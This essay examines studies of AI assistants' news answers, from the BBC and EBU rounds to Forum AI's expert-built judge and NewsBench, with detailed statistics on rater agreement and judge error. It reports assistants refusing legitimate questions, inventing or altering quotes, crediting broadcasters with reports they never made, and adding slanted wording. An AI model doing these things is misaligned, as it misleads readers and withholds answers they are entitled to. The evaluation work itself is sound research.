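| Copilot | 84 | 14 | 35 | 9 | 24 |
| Gemini | 72 | 18 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
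| Perplexity | 83 | 7 | 37 | 6 | 20 |
| All four | 323 | 49 | 116 | 25 | 70 |

The BBC says its journalists reviewed 362 answers, but the counts in its tables add up to 323 on every criterion, and it does not explain the difference. Its published percentages match the smaller total. For example, raters found significant accuracy problems in 100 answers, which the BBC later quoted as 31 per cent. That is the percentage of 323 answers, whereas 100 out of 362 would be 28 per cent.

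The ranking of the assistants depends on which ratings count as failures. Gemini had the highest rate of significant impartiality problems, 25 per cent, and Perplexity the lowest, 8 per cent. If "some issues" count as well, Gemini's rate is 47 per cent and Perplexity's is 53 per cent. On editorialisation, Gemini had the highest rate of significant issues but the lowest rate of issues overall. Gemini refused to answer 12 questions, most of which named prominent politicians, so its rates leave out some of the questions most likely to draw a biased answer.

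On reliability, the BBC wrote only that a small test using Krippendorff's alpha "showed moderate agreement". It gave no coefficient, no sample size and no breakdown by criterion, so good agreement about accuracy could have concealed poor agreement about impartiality. If "moderate" meant 0.4 to 0.6, as on Landis and Koch's scale, and if the result held for significant impartiality problems, it is possible to estimate how many of the flags a second journalist would have confirmed. When raters flag a share p of answers, the chance that a second rater confirms a flag is about

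p + alpha × (1 − p)

If p is 0.15, the chance that a second journalist would repeat a rating of significant partiality is between 49 and 66 per cent. Another journalist would then have given a milder rating to between a third and a half of the 49 answers flagged for significant partiality.

### The second round, with 22 broadcasters

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, joined the BBC for a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 core questions to the free versions of the same four assistants. Eighteen of the broadcasters translated the questions into their own language. The broadcasters' journalists rated 2,709 answers to the core questions and 353 answers to questions of local interest. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced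 both, so the error rates apply to the versions tested at the time.

Raters found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of core answers. The most common problem was sourcing (31 per cent), followed by accuracy (20 per cent) and context (14 per cent). Six per cent of answers failed to separate opinion from fact.

In the second round, the EBU assessed neutrality under other criteria rather than through a separate impartiality question. Under the editorialisation criterion, raters looked for value-laden words that an assistant had added to what its cited source said. Under the context criterion, they checked whether an answer gave a non-expert enough information and relevant perspectives to avoid being misled, which the EBU considered necessary for an answer to be fair and impartial.

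The 14 per cent rate for context therefore covers both missing viewpoints and missing facts. In one answer for Czech Radio, Copilot used an article about a debate between two opposing views but gave only one of them, which favoured that side. In another, for the Italian broadcaster Rai, it described the salvage of a sunken yacht without mentioning that a diver had died, an omission that did not favour any side.

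The editorialisation question also cannot replace the impartiality question. In the BBC's first round, raters found significant impartiality problems in 49 answers and significant editorialisation in 25, so at least 24 of the 49 had no significant editorialisation.

| Assistant (May and June 2025) | Applicable answers | Significant editorialisation | Some | Share significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
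| ChatGPT | 458 | 17 | 64 | 3.7% |
| Copilot | 556 | 19 | 57 | 3.4% |
| Gemini | 555 | 64 | 100 | 11.5% |
| Perplexity | 608 | 41 | 84 | 6.7% |
| All four | 2,177 | 141 | 305 | 6.5% |

The EBU gives the overall rate as 6 per cent, or 141 of 2,221 answers. The table covers 2,177 answers because it excludes 44 that raters marked as not citing their broadcaster's content. The EBU's appendix contains no agreement statistic for this or any other criterion.

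The editorialisation question applied only when an answer used a broadcaster's content or claimed to. Loaded adjectives in an answer that cited only Wikipedia did not count. The rate is therefore closer to a measure of the risk to broadcasters' reputations than of how often AI answers took sides.

### The EBU's list of errors

Along with the results, the BBC and the EBU published a guide for AI companies, newsrooms and researchers. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) divides the errors that raters found into 38 types.

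| Category | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Accuracy (8) | Invented facts; unfaithful use of a source; outdated information; wrong chronology; wrong cause; wrong scope; misdescribed people, places or institutions; faulty reasoning |
| Direct quotes (4) | Invented; altered; wrong speaker; not marked as a quote |
| Context (3) | Missing facts; missing viewpoints; irrelevant material |
| Opinion and fact (2) | Opinion not marked as opinion; opinion credited to the wrong source |
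| Editorialisation (1) | Misleading views in the assistant's own voice, not marked as such |
| Sourcing (14) | No sources; key claims without sources; sources that are irrelevant, too many or too few, outdated, unsuitable in kind, poorly edited or partisan; sources that do not support the claim; sources that are hard to check; invented links; false claims about what sources exist; unverifiable claims about sources; wrong credit for syndicated material |
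| Operation (6) | Oversensitivity to the wording of a question; refusal of legitimate questions; breaches of journalistic ethics; unsuitable language; unsuitable tone; overconfidence |

The type most closely related to impartiality is a missing viewpoint. The EBU's definition of this includes false balance and failing to show how strong opposing opinions are. Raters need to know the evidence on the question to apply that definition.

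The list drew on examples that the raters had already collected, so they did not use it as a codebook. It could be useful as one in a later round. If two raters disagreed about an answer, the types they chose would show whether they had noticed different faults or had judged the same fault more or less severely. Because the types overlap, the raters would need a rule for faults that fit more than one.

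### "Strict" safeguards and "aggressive" actions

One of the BBC's questions was "Who could use the assisted dying law?" Copilot's answer listed the conditions in a bill for England and Wales. A terminally ill adult expected to die within six months would have to make two witnessed declarations and get approval from two doctors and a High Court judge. The answer then described these as "strict safeguards to prevent coercion".

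The rater called this editorialising, because some people thought the safeguards were not strict enough and the answer did not make clear that "strict" was an MP's opinion. The BBC traced the word to Kim Leadbeater, the MP who had proposed the bill, and pointed out that the answer omitted the opponents quoted in the BBC's coverage.

The rater had a good reason to object, since "strict" accepts the supporters' position on a disputed point. But another careful rater could have passed the answer, because the question was about eligibility, two doctors and a judge are strict safeguards in an ordinary sense of the word, and the answer ended by noting "strong opinions on both sides". A third rater might have objected more to the end of the sentence containing "strict", which said the safeguards would ensure that the decision was made freely. This predicts that the law will work, and the first rater's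 published comment doesn't mention it.

The two studies' definitions also classify the word "strict" differently. It appeared in a quotation in the BBC's coverage, so under the EBU's definition the AI did not add it, and the fault would be presenting an opinion as fact. Under the BBC's definition, the rater has to decide whether the facts in the source support the word, which means deciding whether the safeguards are strict.

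The other disputed answer was Perplexity's reply to "Why did Iran attack Israel?" It said that Iran "initially showed restraint" after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and that Israel's "aggressive actions" against Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, had forced Iran to reconsider. It concluded that Iran's missile attack of October 2024 was "a calculated response". The rater identified the main source as an analysis by Jeremy Bowen and could not find the phrases about restraint and aggression in it. The BBC found no such descriptions of either country's actions in any of the answer's sources.

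This rating is easier to defend than the one about "strict", because anyone can search the sources for the words. Raters still have to judge how serious the fault was. "Aggressive" can describe the intensity of a military campaign, and the answer did report a major offensive and a massive air strike. It can also imply that Israel was the aggressor. Together with "restraint", it makes Iran look like the more reasonable party. Raters from opposing sides might agree that Perplexity added the words but disagree about whether the fault was minor or significant, much as the Stanford students disagreed about the news from Beirut.

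An answer can also mislead by taking no position. Gemini's answer to the BBC's researchers left it up to each individual to decide whether the nurse Lucy Letby was innocent. The BBC called this misleading because a jury had convicted her. But a rater who defined impartiality as not taking sides could have rated the answer impartial.

In one of the EBU's examples, the German broadcaster ARD objected to a Gemini answer stating that slowing climate change required "a drastic and rapid reduction of these emissions to zero". The answer was clearly at fault for crediting such statements to ARD's news programme without linking to a report. It is less clear that the statement is an opinion, since it concerns what would slow climate change. The EBU's definition counts any value judgement missing from the cited source as editorialisation, even a well-supported one, but excludes slanted judgements copied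 from the source. The rating therefore measures how faithfully an answer follows its source, which is a measure of impartiality only if the source is impartial. Both sides in the dispute over the BBC's Gaza coverage would deny that this coverage is.

### One journalist, four answers

In the BBC round, the same journalist rated all four assistants' answers to a question. This makes comparisons between assistants fairer, because a strict rater is strict with all of them. But it makes the overall rates less certain, because one person's view of a question affects four answers at once.

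The tables contain about 7.2 answers per journalist. If we guess that each journalist's ratings have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, the usual correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (7.2 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.24. The 323 answers then give roughly as much information about the overall rate as 144 independently rated ones. The margin of error around the 15 per cent for impartiality grows from about 4 percentage points to about 6, before allowing for any strictness that all BBC journalists share.

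In many cases, the rater had written an article that the answer cited. An author can spot a distortion that an outsider would miss, such as a statement attributed to the wrong person. But authors may treat their own choice of facts as the standard and mark down an answer that reasonably made a different choice.

Hiding the assistants' names guards against favouritism only if raters can't recognise the assistants by their style. All four Copilot answers on news topics that the BBC printed in full end with a question to the reader, such as "What are your thoughts on this proposed law?" A journalist with several sets of answers could have noticed the pattern, although it would not have revealed the brand.

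### Checks that could not find missed problems

The EBU added a second stage of checking. Project teams at each broadcaster reviewed every significant issue their raters had recorded to see whether the evidence was clear and the category correct. They also checked that raters had logged sourcing problems properly. They resolved inconsistencies by comparing similar cases and, where necessary, consulting the rater and the central team. The central team then did its own check. The published ratings therefore include any changes made during this review, so they are not simply the raters' original judgments.

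The review of significant issues could remove false alarms, but it gave nobody a reason to reread answers that raters had passed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers have a significant fault, and raters catch 60 of these and wrongly flag 30 others. Before checking, the measured rate is 9 per cent, close to the true rate of 10 per cent. A perfect check removes the 30 false alarms, so every remaining flag is correct, but the measured rate falls to 6 per cent, further from the true rate. Such a check makes the published examples more trustworthy, but not necessarily the rate.

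Raters probably missed some problems. Journalists told the EBU that reviewing one answer could take several hours, partly because poor sourcing made the claims hard to trace. To estimate how much the raters missed, the project teams would have needed a second person to rate a random sample of answers, including answers the first rater had not flagged.

Raters could also inflate the headline rates of 51 and 45 per cent by wrongly flagging issues, because an answer counts if it has a significant issue on any criterion. If raters wrongly flagged 5 per cent of answers on each of seven criteria, and did so independently, 30 per cent of flawless answers would receive at least one flag. Actual mistakes probably cluster in the same answers, which would make the effect smaller, but the headline rates still depend partly on how many criteria the raters assessed.

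### Comparing countries and rounds

Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, rated answers in both Finnish and Swedish, so the EBU had 23 sets of ratings with about 118 core answers each. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26 to 67 per cent across sets. If every set had the same underlying rate of 45 per cent, chance would typically produce a range of about 36 to 54 per cent, so chance alone can't account for the differences. The range for editorialisation was 2 to 15 per cent, only a little wider than the 2 to 11 per cent that chance would typically produce.

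Some of the variation must come from the assistants. For example, they were less likely to omit links altogether when answering in English, and counting links doesn't depend on a rater's judgment. But the EBU concedes that differences in how broadcasters interpreted the questions and the scale probably contributed too. A broadcaster with a high rate may have received worse answers or had stricter raters, and the published data can't separate the two.

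Broadcasters that share a language could exchange answers to separate differences in their journalists' strictness from differences in the answers themselves. ARD and ZDF in Germany and SRF in Switzerland all rated answers in German. If SRF's journalists found many more faults than ARD's in the same answers, SRF's would be the stricter raters. Yle's two sets offer another comparison, since both came from one organisation.

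Translation may also have changed the task. The EBU lists one of its core questions as "Is climate change getting better?", but prints ARD's exchange with Gemini under "Can climate change be stopped?" The second version invites an answer about what people should do, which is more likely to contain the value judgements that ARD's rater flagged.

The EBU also suggests that assistants may give different facts to users in different countries. Its example is a question about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The answer for Radio-Canada named Canada and Mexico as the main targets, while the answer for the Belgian broadcaster VRT named the European Union. But Radio-Canada's answer came from ChatGPT and VRT's came from Perplexity, so the difference may have nothing to do with the country.

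Comparing only the BBC's own ratings in the two rounds avoids differences between broadcasters. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 to 37 per cent, and the share with a significant failure to separate opinion from fact fell from 12 to 3 per cent. The assistants may well have improved. But the second round also used fewer criteria, different questions and free versions of all the products, and project teams reviewed the significant issues. Any of these differences could have changed the rate, and the review could have lowered it even if the answers were just as bad.

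### Which results are well supported

The factual errors are the most reliable findings because readers can check them without trusting the rater. In December 2024, ChatGPT listed Ismail Haniyeh among Hamas's leaders, although he had died in July. Several assistants named Francis as pope after Leo XIV had succeeded him. In the first round, 62 answers quoted BBC articles, and 8 of the quotations were altered or missing from the article cited.

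Even when an error is certain, its severity is open to judgement. Perplexity misquoted a statement by the family of the singer Liam Payne, changing "kind, funny and brave soul" to "kind, loving, and brave soul". Whether this would materially mislead a reader is debatable.

Journalists can check some faults that bear on impartiality in the same way. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, but SVT said that, as an organisation, it had never criticised him. Journalists can check who expressed an opinion without judging whether the opinion is fair.

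The largest gap between assistants is also well supported. Raters found significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of Gemini's answers, compared with 24 per cent for ChatGPT and 15 per cent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Differences in how strict the raters were could not plausibly explain this gap, because 42 per cent of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific source, which is more than the share of any other assistant's answers with significant sourcing problems of any kind. But the instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material may have made the problem worse. The EBU suspects that Gemini responded by writing phrases such as "according to" the broadcaster without finding its reports, so the gap might be smaller for ordinary questions.

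Gemini's sourcing may also have affected its editorialisation rate, which was about three times ChatGPT's or Copilot's. An opinion counted as editorialisation if the answer attributed it to the broadcaster, and Gemini often credited broadcasters without evidence. An equally opinionated answer from another assistant might not have been counted because it named no broadcaster. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but it doesn't establish that Gemini's answers were three times as partial.

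Raters flagged more answers to questions that an assistant would be expected to struggle with, and not only political ones, which is some evidence that the ratings measured real faults. Leaving sourcing aside, they found significant issues in 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, 40 per cent of answers about whether Orbán was a dictator, and 47 per cent of answers about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake, a factual question on which the figures in sources had changed quickly.

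The overall rate of editorialisation has much weaker support. It depends on one person's decision that a word was loaded, on the boundary between "some" and "significant" issues, and on whether the answer seemed to attribute the word to the broadcaster. In the EBU round, raters gave "some issues" to 305 answers and "significant issues" to 141. Counting both would raise the rate from 6.5 to 20.5 per cent. At most, the figures show that raters found some clear cases of editorialisation in mid-2025 and judged most answers free of it.

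### The broadcasters' stake in the result

The organisations that ran these studies have a financial interest in how people see AI assistants. According to the EBU report, AI answers may be drawing readers away from news sites, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The EBU (2025) and its members have also pressed regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and digital services. A campaign described in Radiodays Europe's *Facts In, Facts Out* drew on the results and calls on AI companies to use news content only with permission and to pay for it.

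The broadcasters took precautions against biasing the study toward the result they wanted. They hid the assistants' names, had research specialists review the wording of the questions, and in the second round gave raters examples of the difference between "some" and "significant" issues. They chose core questions that were relevant and had published coverage available, without considering difficulty. They told raters to judge each answer by the facts on the day it was generated. They reported the fall in the BBC's error rate and published counts that outsiders can recalculate.

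These precautions guard better against favouritism towards one assistant than against a shared reluctance to approve of AI answers in general. The raters worked for organisations whose content the assistants were using, and applied those organisations' editorial standards. Independent raters could have judged a sample of the same answers. The BBC suggested in its first report that a regulator or research institute might be best placed to run regular evaluations.

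The EBU also went beyond the measurements when it said in its summary that AI "routinely misrepresents news content". The 45 per cent headline rate includes answers whose only significant fault was the lack of a direct link. Among answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 15 per cent misrepresented it through significant inaccuracy, which is still a serious rate for a news service.

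When it published the study, the EBU was looking for ways to continue it on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the 45 per cent figure in a call for enforceable rules on AI companies, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, the answers behind that figure were more than a year old.

The EBU says the method takes too much of journalists' time to serve as a regular benchmark. Automating the ratings is one possible solution. *Accuracy, trust, and style* (2025), from the BBC, describes a model that BBC engineers are adapting to the BBC's editorial guidelines and that can also check other AI systems' output against them. Before testing such a model as a judge of impartiality, the BBC would need to measure how well its own journalists agree on which answers are impartial.

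## Forum AI's expert panel and its automated judge

The American company Forum AI published a figure for how well its experts agree on whether an AI answer is neutral, which the BBC and the EBU did not. A few experts write and test a codebook, and an automated judge then applies it to thousands of answers. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.72 between two experts and a judge that matched the experts' final labels on about 86 per cent of test answers. These figures are respectable for such a difficult judgement, but too low to support the failure rate the company announced for the leading chatbots. If most answers are neutral, even a modest error rate among them can produce more false flags than correct ones.

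### From interviews to a codebook

Forum AI begins by interviewing senior practitioners. Its experts on news come from intelligence analysis, foreign policy, journalism, law, economics and academia. Interviewers show them real AI answers and ask what they noticed in each answer, what they compared it with, and what would have changed their verdict. Goldfarb and colleagues found that experts from different professions tended to follow similar steps. They decided what kind of answer the prompt called for, checked how the answer handled the prompt's assumptions, looked for signs of quality specific to the subject, and then judged the answer as a whole.

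A small group of the company's own experts turned the interviews into a codebook and revised it until outside experts could apply it consistently. The group wanted the codebook to record how experts reason rather than what they conclude, but the two are hard to separate when judging impartiality. For example, one rule forbids treating a weakly supported claim as the equal of a well-supported one, and raters can't apply it without deciding which claims are well supported.

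The codebook defines a neutral answer as one that presents information "without framing that implicitly favors particular political positions". Raters judge whether each answer is approximately neutral. If it isn't, they also decide whether it leans left, right or neither in American political terms. Goldfarb and colleagues do not claim that this is the only or best definition of neutrality.

### Sorting prompts before judging answers

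The experts concluded that neutrality depends on the question as well as the answer, so raters first sort each prompt by type. The types include factual questions, requests to argue a side, loaded questions, questions about what should be done, and open questions that invite a nuanced answer. Each type has its own rules, with examples that pass and fail.

Suppose a user types, "Make the case for keeping the congestion charge." The four-sentence answer about revenue, traffic, air quality and the hospital's support would pass, because the codebook counts faithfully carrying out such a request as neutral. A refusal would fail. If the user had asked whether the charge had worked, the same answer would probably fail because it gives only the supporters' evidence.

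A loaded question contains a false premise or a pejorative description, such as "Why does the council keep robbing motorists with the congestion charge?" The codebook requires an answer to correct the premise without overcorrecting. An answer saying that the council needs money and drivers are an easy target would fail because it accepts the premise. An answer saying that the charge is not robbery and that drivers should be grateful for cleaner air would also fail, because it takes the council's side. To pass, an answer could say that the charge is a legal fee, give the council's reasons for it, and explain why critics think it is unfair to low-paid people.

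Sorting prompts avoids penalising a chatbot for writing a one-sided speech that the user asked for, as a single rule for all prompts would. But two raters who sort the same prompt differently can reach opposite verdicts. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a test with two prompts, "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". ChatGPT failed both because it agreed with whichever statement it was given. Grok failed both because it took the right-wing position each time, while Claude and Gemini passed. A bare statement is neither clearly a question nor clearly a request, and a rater who took each one as an instruction to argue the point would have had to pass ChatGPT on both.

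Goldfarb and colleagues report how often raters agreed on the final verdict but not how often they agreed on the type of prompt. Their figures therefore can't show how many disagreements began when raters classified the prompt. A clearer rule for classifying prompts might have prevented those disagreements.

### Two raters and a senior expert

Forum AI recruits labelers for their experience in the subject, and before joining a panel they work through practice cases that test how thoroughly they reason. Most of them are not the senior experts who shaped the codebook. For the neutrality test, two labelers separately rated about 160 answers that had not been used to develop the judge. A senior expert then settled each disagreement to produce the adjudicated labels.

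| What raters decided | Alpha between two experts, development set | Alpha between two experts, test set (95% interval) | Judge's F1 against final labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or not | 0.79 | 0.72 (0.60 to 0.83) | 0.86 |
| Leans left, right or neither | 0.68 | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.78) | 0.79 |
| Type of source cited | 0.82 | 0.83 (0.76 to 0.89) | 0.81 |
| Source is state-controlled | 0.93 | 0.69 (0.52 to 0.83) | 0.97 |

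The experts agreed most on the type of source, which is the easiest of the four to check. Agreement on neutrality was 0.72, above the paper's minimum of 0.67, but the interval extends down to 0.60, so the true level could be below the minimum. Agreement on political lean was just below the minimum, which Goldfarb and colleagues attribute partly to having three categories instead of two. Alpha already accounts for chance matches being rarer with three categories, though the extra distinction may still be harder to draw.

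The mix of answers also helped to raise the alpha. Goldfarb and colleagues had included extra examples of rare categories so that they could measure each one properly. Only answers that fail the neutrality check are rated for lean, and 99 of the 159 test answers were. If about 62 per cent of the answers failed, the disagreement expected by chance is 2 × 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.47, and an alpha of 0.72 means that the experts disagreed on about 13 per cent of answers, or 21 of them. In a more ordinary set, where each expert failed 24 per cent of answers, the same rate of disagreement would give an alpha of about 0.64. The experts might disagree less on ordinary answers, though, if the extra examples were unusually hard.

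The interval is also narrower than the real uncertainty. Goldfarb and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly resampling the answers, which shows how much alpha might change with different answers. They kept the same two raters throughout, so the interval doesn't account for how much the labels might change with different experts. They concede that they don't know whether an equally qualified panel would have produced materially different labels.

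There are only two possible verdicts, so when the two raters disagree, the senior expert has to side with one of them. About 21 of the final labels are therefore verdicts that one rater had rejected. The company treats persistent disagreement as a sign that a rule is unclear and rewrites the rule. If it decides that experts differ for deeper reasons, which it calls "reasonable pluralism", it asks a larger group and takes a majority vote if necessary. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a single label hides real ambiguity, and they plan to mark ambiguous cases in future.

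### How closely the judge follows the experts

Forum AI next builds an automated judge to reproduce the experts' labels. Its engineers compare the judge's labels with the experts' on the development set, revise the judge where agreement is lowest, and check each new version by hand. They don't change the codebook at this stage, so they can't adjust the definition of neutrality to suit the software. They stop when agreement no longer improves or when the judge agrees with the experts about as closely as the experts agree with each other.

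F1, the measure they use for the final test, combines two others. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that the experts' labels confirm, and recall is the share of the experts' flags that the judge finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so a judge can't score well by flagging everything or by flagging only the most obvious cases.

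The paper gives averages instead of counts, but one set of counts reproduces all of them. In that set, the experts would have failed 99 answers and rated 60 neutral. The judge would have flagged 88 of the 99, missed 11, and wrongly flagged 11 of the 60. Precision, recall and F1 for failing answers are then all 88 ÷ 99, or 0.89. For neutral answers, all three are 49 ÷ 60, or 0.82. Weighting the two F1 scores by the number of answers in each group gives the published 0.86. On these counts, alpha between the judge and the final labels would be about 0.71, almost the same as between the two experts. The judge therefore reproduces this panel's labels well, including any errors the experts share.

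Goldfarb and colleagues also argue that a capable AI model can't match their judge without expert guidance. They tested this on source quality but not on neutrality. They gave two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, a brief task description and some examples, and had each build its own judge. The kappa for agreement with the experts on which sources were bad was 0.79 for the expert-guided judge, 0.30 for Codex's judge and 0.03 for Claude Code's.

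The comparison did not test expertise fairly, because the agents had seen neither the codebook nor any expert labels, and each created its own five-point scale. They had little chance of matching the experts' decision to count commercial sources as bad. A better test would give the same model two codebooks, one written by experts and one by careful non-experts, and have a separate panel decide which judge did better. Even the expert-guided judge did much worse on whole answers, where its average sourcing scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.37.

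### The NewsBench results

Forum AI released NewsBench, its public comparison of chatbots, in May 2026. The company gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, the economy and other subjects, and collected 12,542 answers. Automated judges scored the answers, although Forum AI calls them "expert-judged". Almost a quarter failed the neutrality check.

| Chatbot | Lean of its neutrality failures | Lean on election prompts | Answers with a factual error |
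|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 16 left for each right | 92% left | 9% |
| Claude | 13 left for each right | 100% left | 41% |
| Gemini | 5 left for each right | 90% left | 25% |
| Grok | 4 right for each left | 76% right | 43% |

Forum AI writes that the pattern "hardened" on election prompts, which is true of Claude and Gemini but not of ChatGPT or Grok. About 94 per cent of ChatGPT's directional failures leaned left overall (a ratio of 16 to 1), compared with 92 per cent on elections. Of Grok's directional failures, 76 per cent leaned right on elections, compared with 80 per cent elsewhere.

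The most widely reported figure was much higher. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that 90 per cent of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. This figure is a poor guide to partiality because any one of the three problems counts as a failure. Nearly 36 per cent of election answers contained a factual error. Across all subjects, about 24 per cent of answers failed on neutrality and 15 per cent cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. These figures add up to only 75 per cent even if no answer had two problems, so election answers must have been worse than average on neutrality or state-controlled sources, or the 90 per cent includes some other sourcing fault.

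The accuracy figures also came out before Forum AI had published a test of the judge that produced them. In the October paper, Goldfarb and colleagues say their work on validating factual accuracy is at an earlier stage and leave the results for a later publication.

### Correcting the failure rate for the judge's mistakes

The share of answers a judge flags is not the share the experts would have flagged. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in medical screening tests. Applied here, it uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of failing answers it flags (also called recall), and its specificity, which is the share of neutral answers it passes.

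A judge's flags consist of failing answers it catches and neutral answers it flags by mistake, so

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the NewsBench judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.85 each, which fits the average recall of 0.85 in the October paper. An observed failure rate of 24 per cent then implies a true rate of (0.24 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ 0.70, or about 13 per cent. Out of 1,000 answers, about 129 would fail by the experts' standard. The judge would flag 109 of them, along with 131 of the 871 neutral answers. More than half of its 240 flags would be wrong, and its F1 for failing answers would be about 0.59. The judge would be no worse than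 before, but neutral answers are much more common here than in the test set, so they produce more false alarms.

The 13 per cent is an illustration rather than an estimate of how the chatbots behaved. It depends on the adjudicated labels being correct and on the judge used in May being as good as the one tested in October. Forum AI wrote in May that its judges had reached 86 per cent agreement with the experts, close to the October result, but the company could have changed the judge in between.

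The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on NewsBench answers as on test answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that, if this holds, the correction works even when failures are much rarer than in the test set. A simpler method, which adjusts the observed rate by the average gap between judge and experts in the test set, would not work in that case. On the counts above, the judge and the experts each failed 99 answers, so the gap is zero and this method would leave the 24 per cent unchanged. But the judge's two kinds of mistake cancelled out only because so many test answers were failures.

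The result also depends heavily on how the judge's mistakes divide between false positives and false negatives. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 would have the same average recall, but the true rate would be 20 per cent. The counts that fit the paper's averages suggest a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.82, which would put the true rate at 8 per cent. Publishing the four counts behind the F1 score would let readers choose between these figures.

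Even with the counts, the 13 per cent would have a wide margin of error. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives about 11 percentage points either way, assuming 99 failing and 60 neutral test answers. Nearly all of this comes from measuring specificity on only about 60 neutral answers, so running the judge on another 12,000 answers would barely reduce it.

Having experts rate answers directly would have given a more precise overall rate. If the true rate were 13 per cent, expert ratings of 159 randomly chosen NewsBench answers would measure it to within about 5 percentage points. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge does better than using the same number of human ratings directly. At a true rate of 13 per cent, the judge's sensitivity and specificity would both have to be above about 0.915. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better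 of two answers, was good enough to beat human ratings alone. A judge is still useful for work that experts have no time for, such as checking new model versions every week, but its mistakes need correcting there too.

### Comparing chatbots with one correction

Ranking chatbots requires the stronger assumption that the judge is equally accurate on each. Suppose two chatbots both have a true failure rate of 13 per cent, but the judge wrongly flags 15 per cent of one's neutral answers and 20 per cent of the other's, perhaps because the second has a blunter style. The observed failure rates are 24 and 28 per cent. Correcting both with the judge's error rates for the first chatbot gives 13 and 19 per cent, which widens the gap from four points to six even though the true rates are equal.

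Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case. The AI models Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. An AI judge, Mistral Large, could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did better with Qwen's. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference.

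Forum AI's judge seems much better than that. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The neutrality judge scores about 0.70 on this measure, and the judges in the biology and mathematics tests score between 0.09 and 0.67. But Goldfarb and colleagues report one set of results for all the chatbots combined, whereas Fiedler recommends publishing error rates for each model separately, with confidence intervals, before comparing models. Error rates may also need to be published separately for each topic. Forum AI's *Expert-in-the-Loop* reports that experts' judgements of bias carry over well within an area as broad as global conflicts. This would be worth testing on Israel and the Palestinians, where reviewers disagree about much more basic matters.

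### Which way the failures lean

Random mistakes undermine the finding about direction less than they undermine the failure rate. If a judge sometimes confuses left and right at random, any lopsided ratio moves closer to even, so these errors can hide a lean but can't create one. Suppose ChatGPT had 170 failures, all leaning left. If the judge mislabelled 10 of them as leaning right, the published ratio would be 160 to 10, or 16 to 1. Wrongly flagged neutral answers would have a similar effect if the judge assigned them to left and right equally often.

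That last condition is doubtful. If false alarms were divided evenly between the two sides, they could account for at most 20 of the 160 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning flags, or 12 per cent. In the illustration above, they make up more than half of all flags. Perhaps the judge was more accurate on ChatGPT's answers, or ChatGPT failed more often than average, or the judge labelled most of its false alarms as leaning neither way. But the judge may instead have labelled most of them as left-leaning, in which case its standard for a neutral answer may be too far to the right.

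A misplaced centre would change both the measured failure rate and the measured direction of bias. For example, a chatbot might give 100 answers, of which 10 lean left, 10 lean right and 80 are neutral. If the experts put the centre too far to the right, they might label 15 of the neutral answers as left-leaning and pass 5 of the right-leaning ones. The failure rate would rise from 20 to 30 per cent, and the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning failures would change from 1 to 1 to 5 to 1. The two experts and the judge could agree on every label, and the Rogan-Gladen correction would not help, because it corrects the judge's results only towards the experts' labels.

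NewsBench is fairly good evidence that Grok's answers are to the right of ChatGPT's. By the same standard, most of ChatGPT's failures were on the left and most of Grok's were on the right, and moving the centre would shift both in the same direction. NewsBench is weaker evidence for the company's claim that "every chatbot picks a side", because that depends on where the centre is. Groseclose and Milyo had the same difficulty when they placed news outlets to the left or right of the average voter.

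### Independent experts with something to sell

Forum AI makes its case for outside experts partly by criticizing the alternatives. Its *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that AI developers who test their own models also decide which failures matter and which results to publish. It adds that most crowd workers can't tell whether an answer about nuclear talks with Iran gives the best version of each side's argument. Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who advises the company and co-wrote the October paper, also objects to government judges. In Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, he argues that officials may set general rules but should not rule on individual answers, because that would lead towards state control of information.

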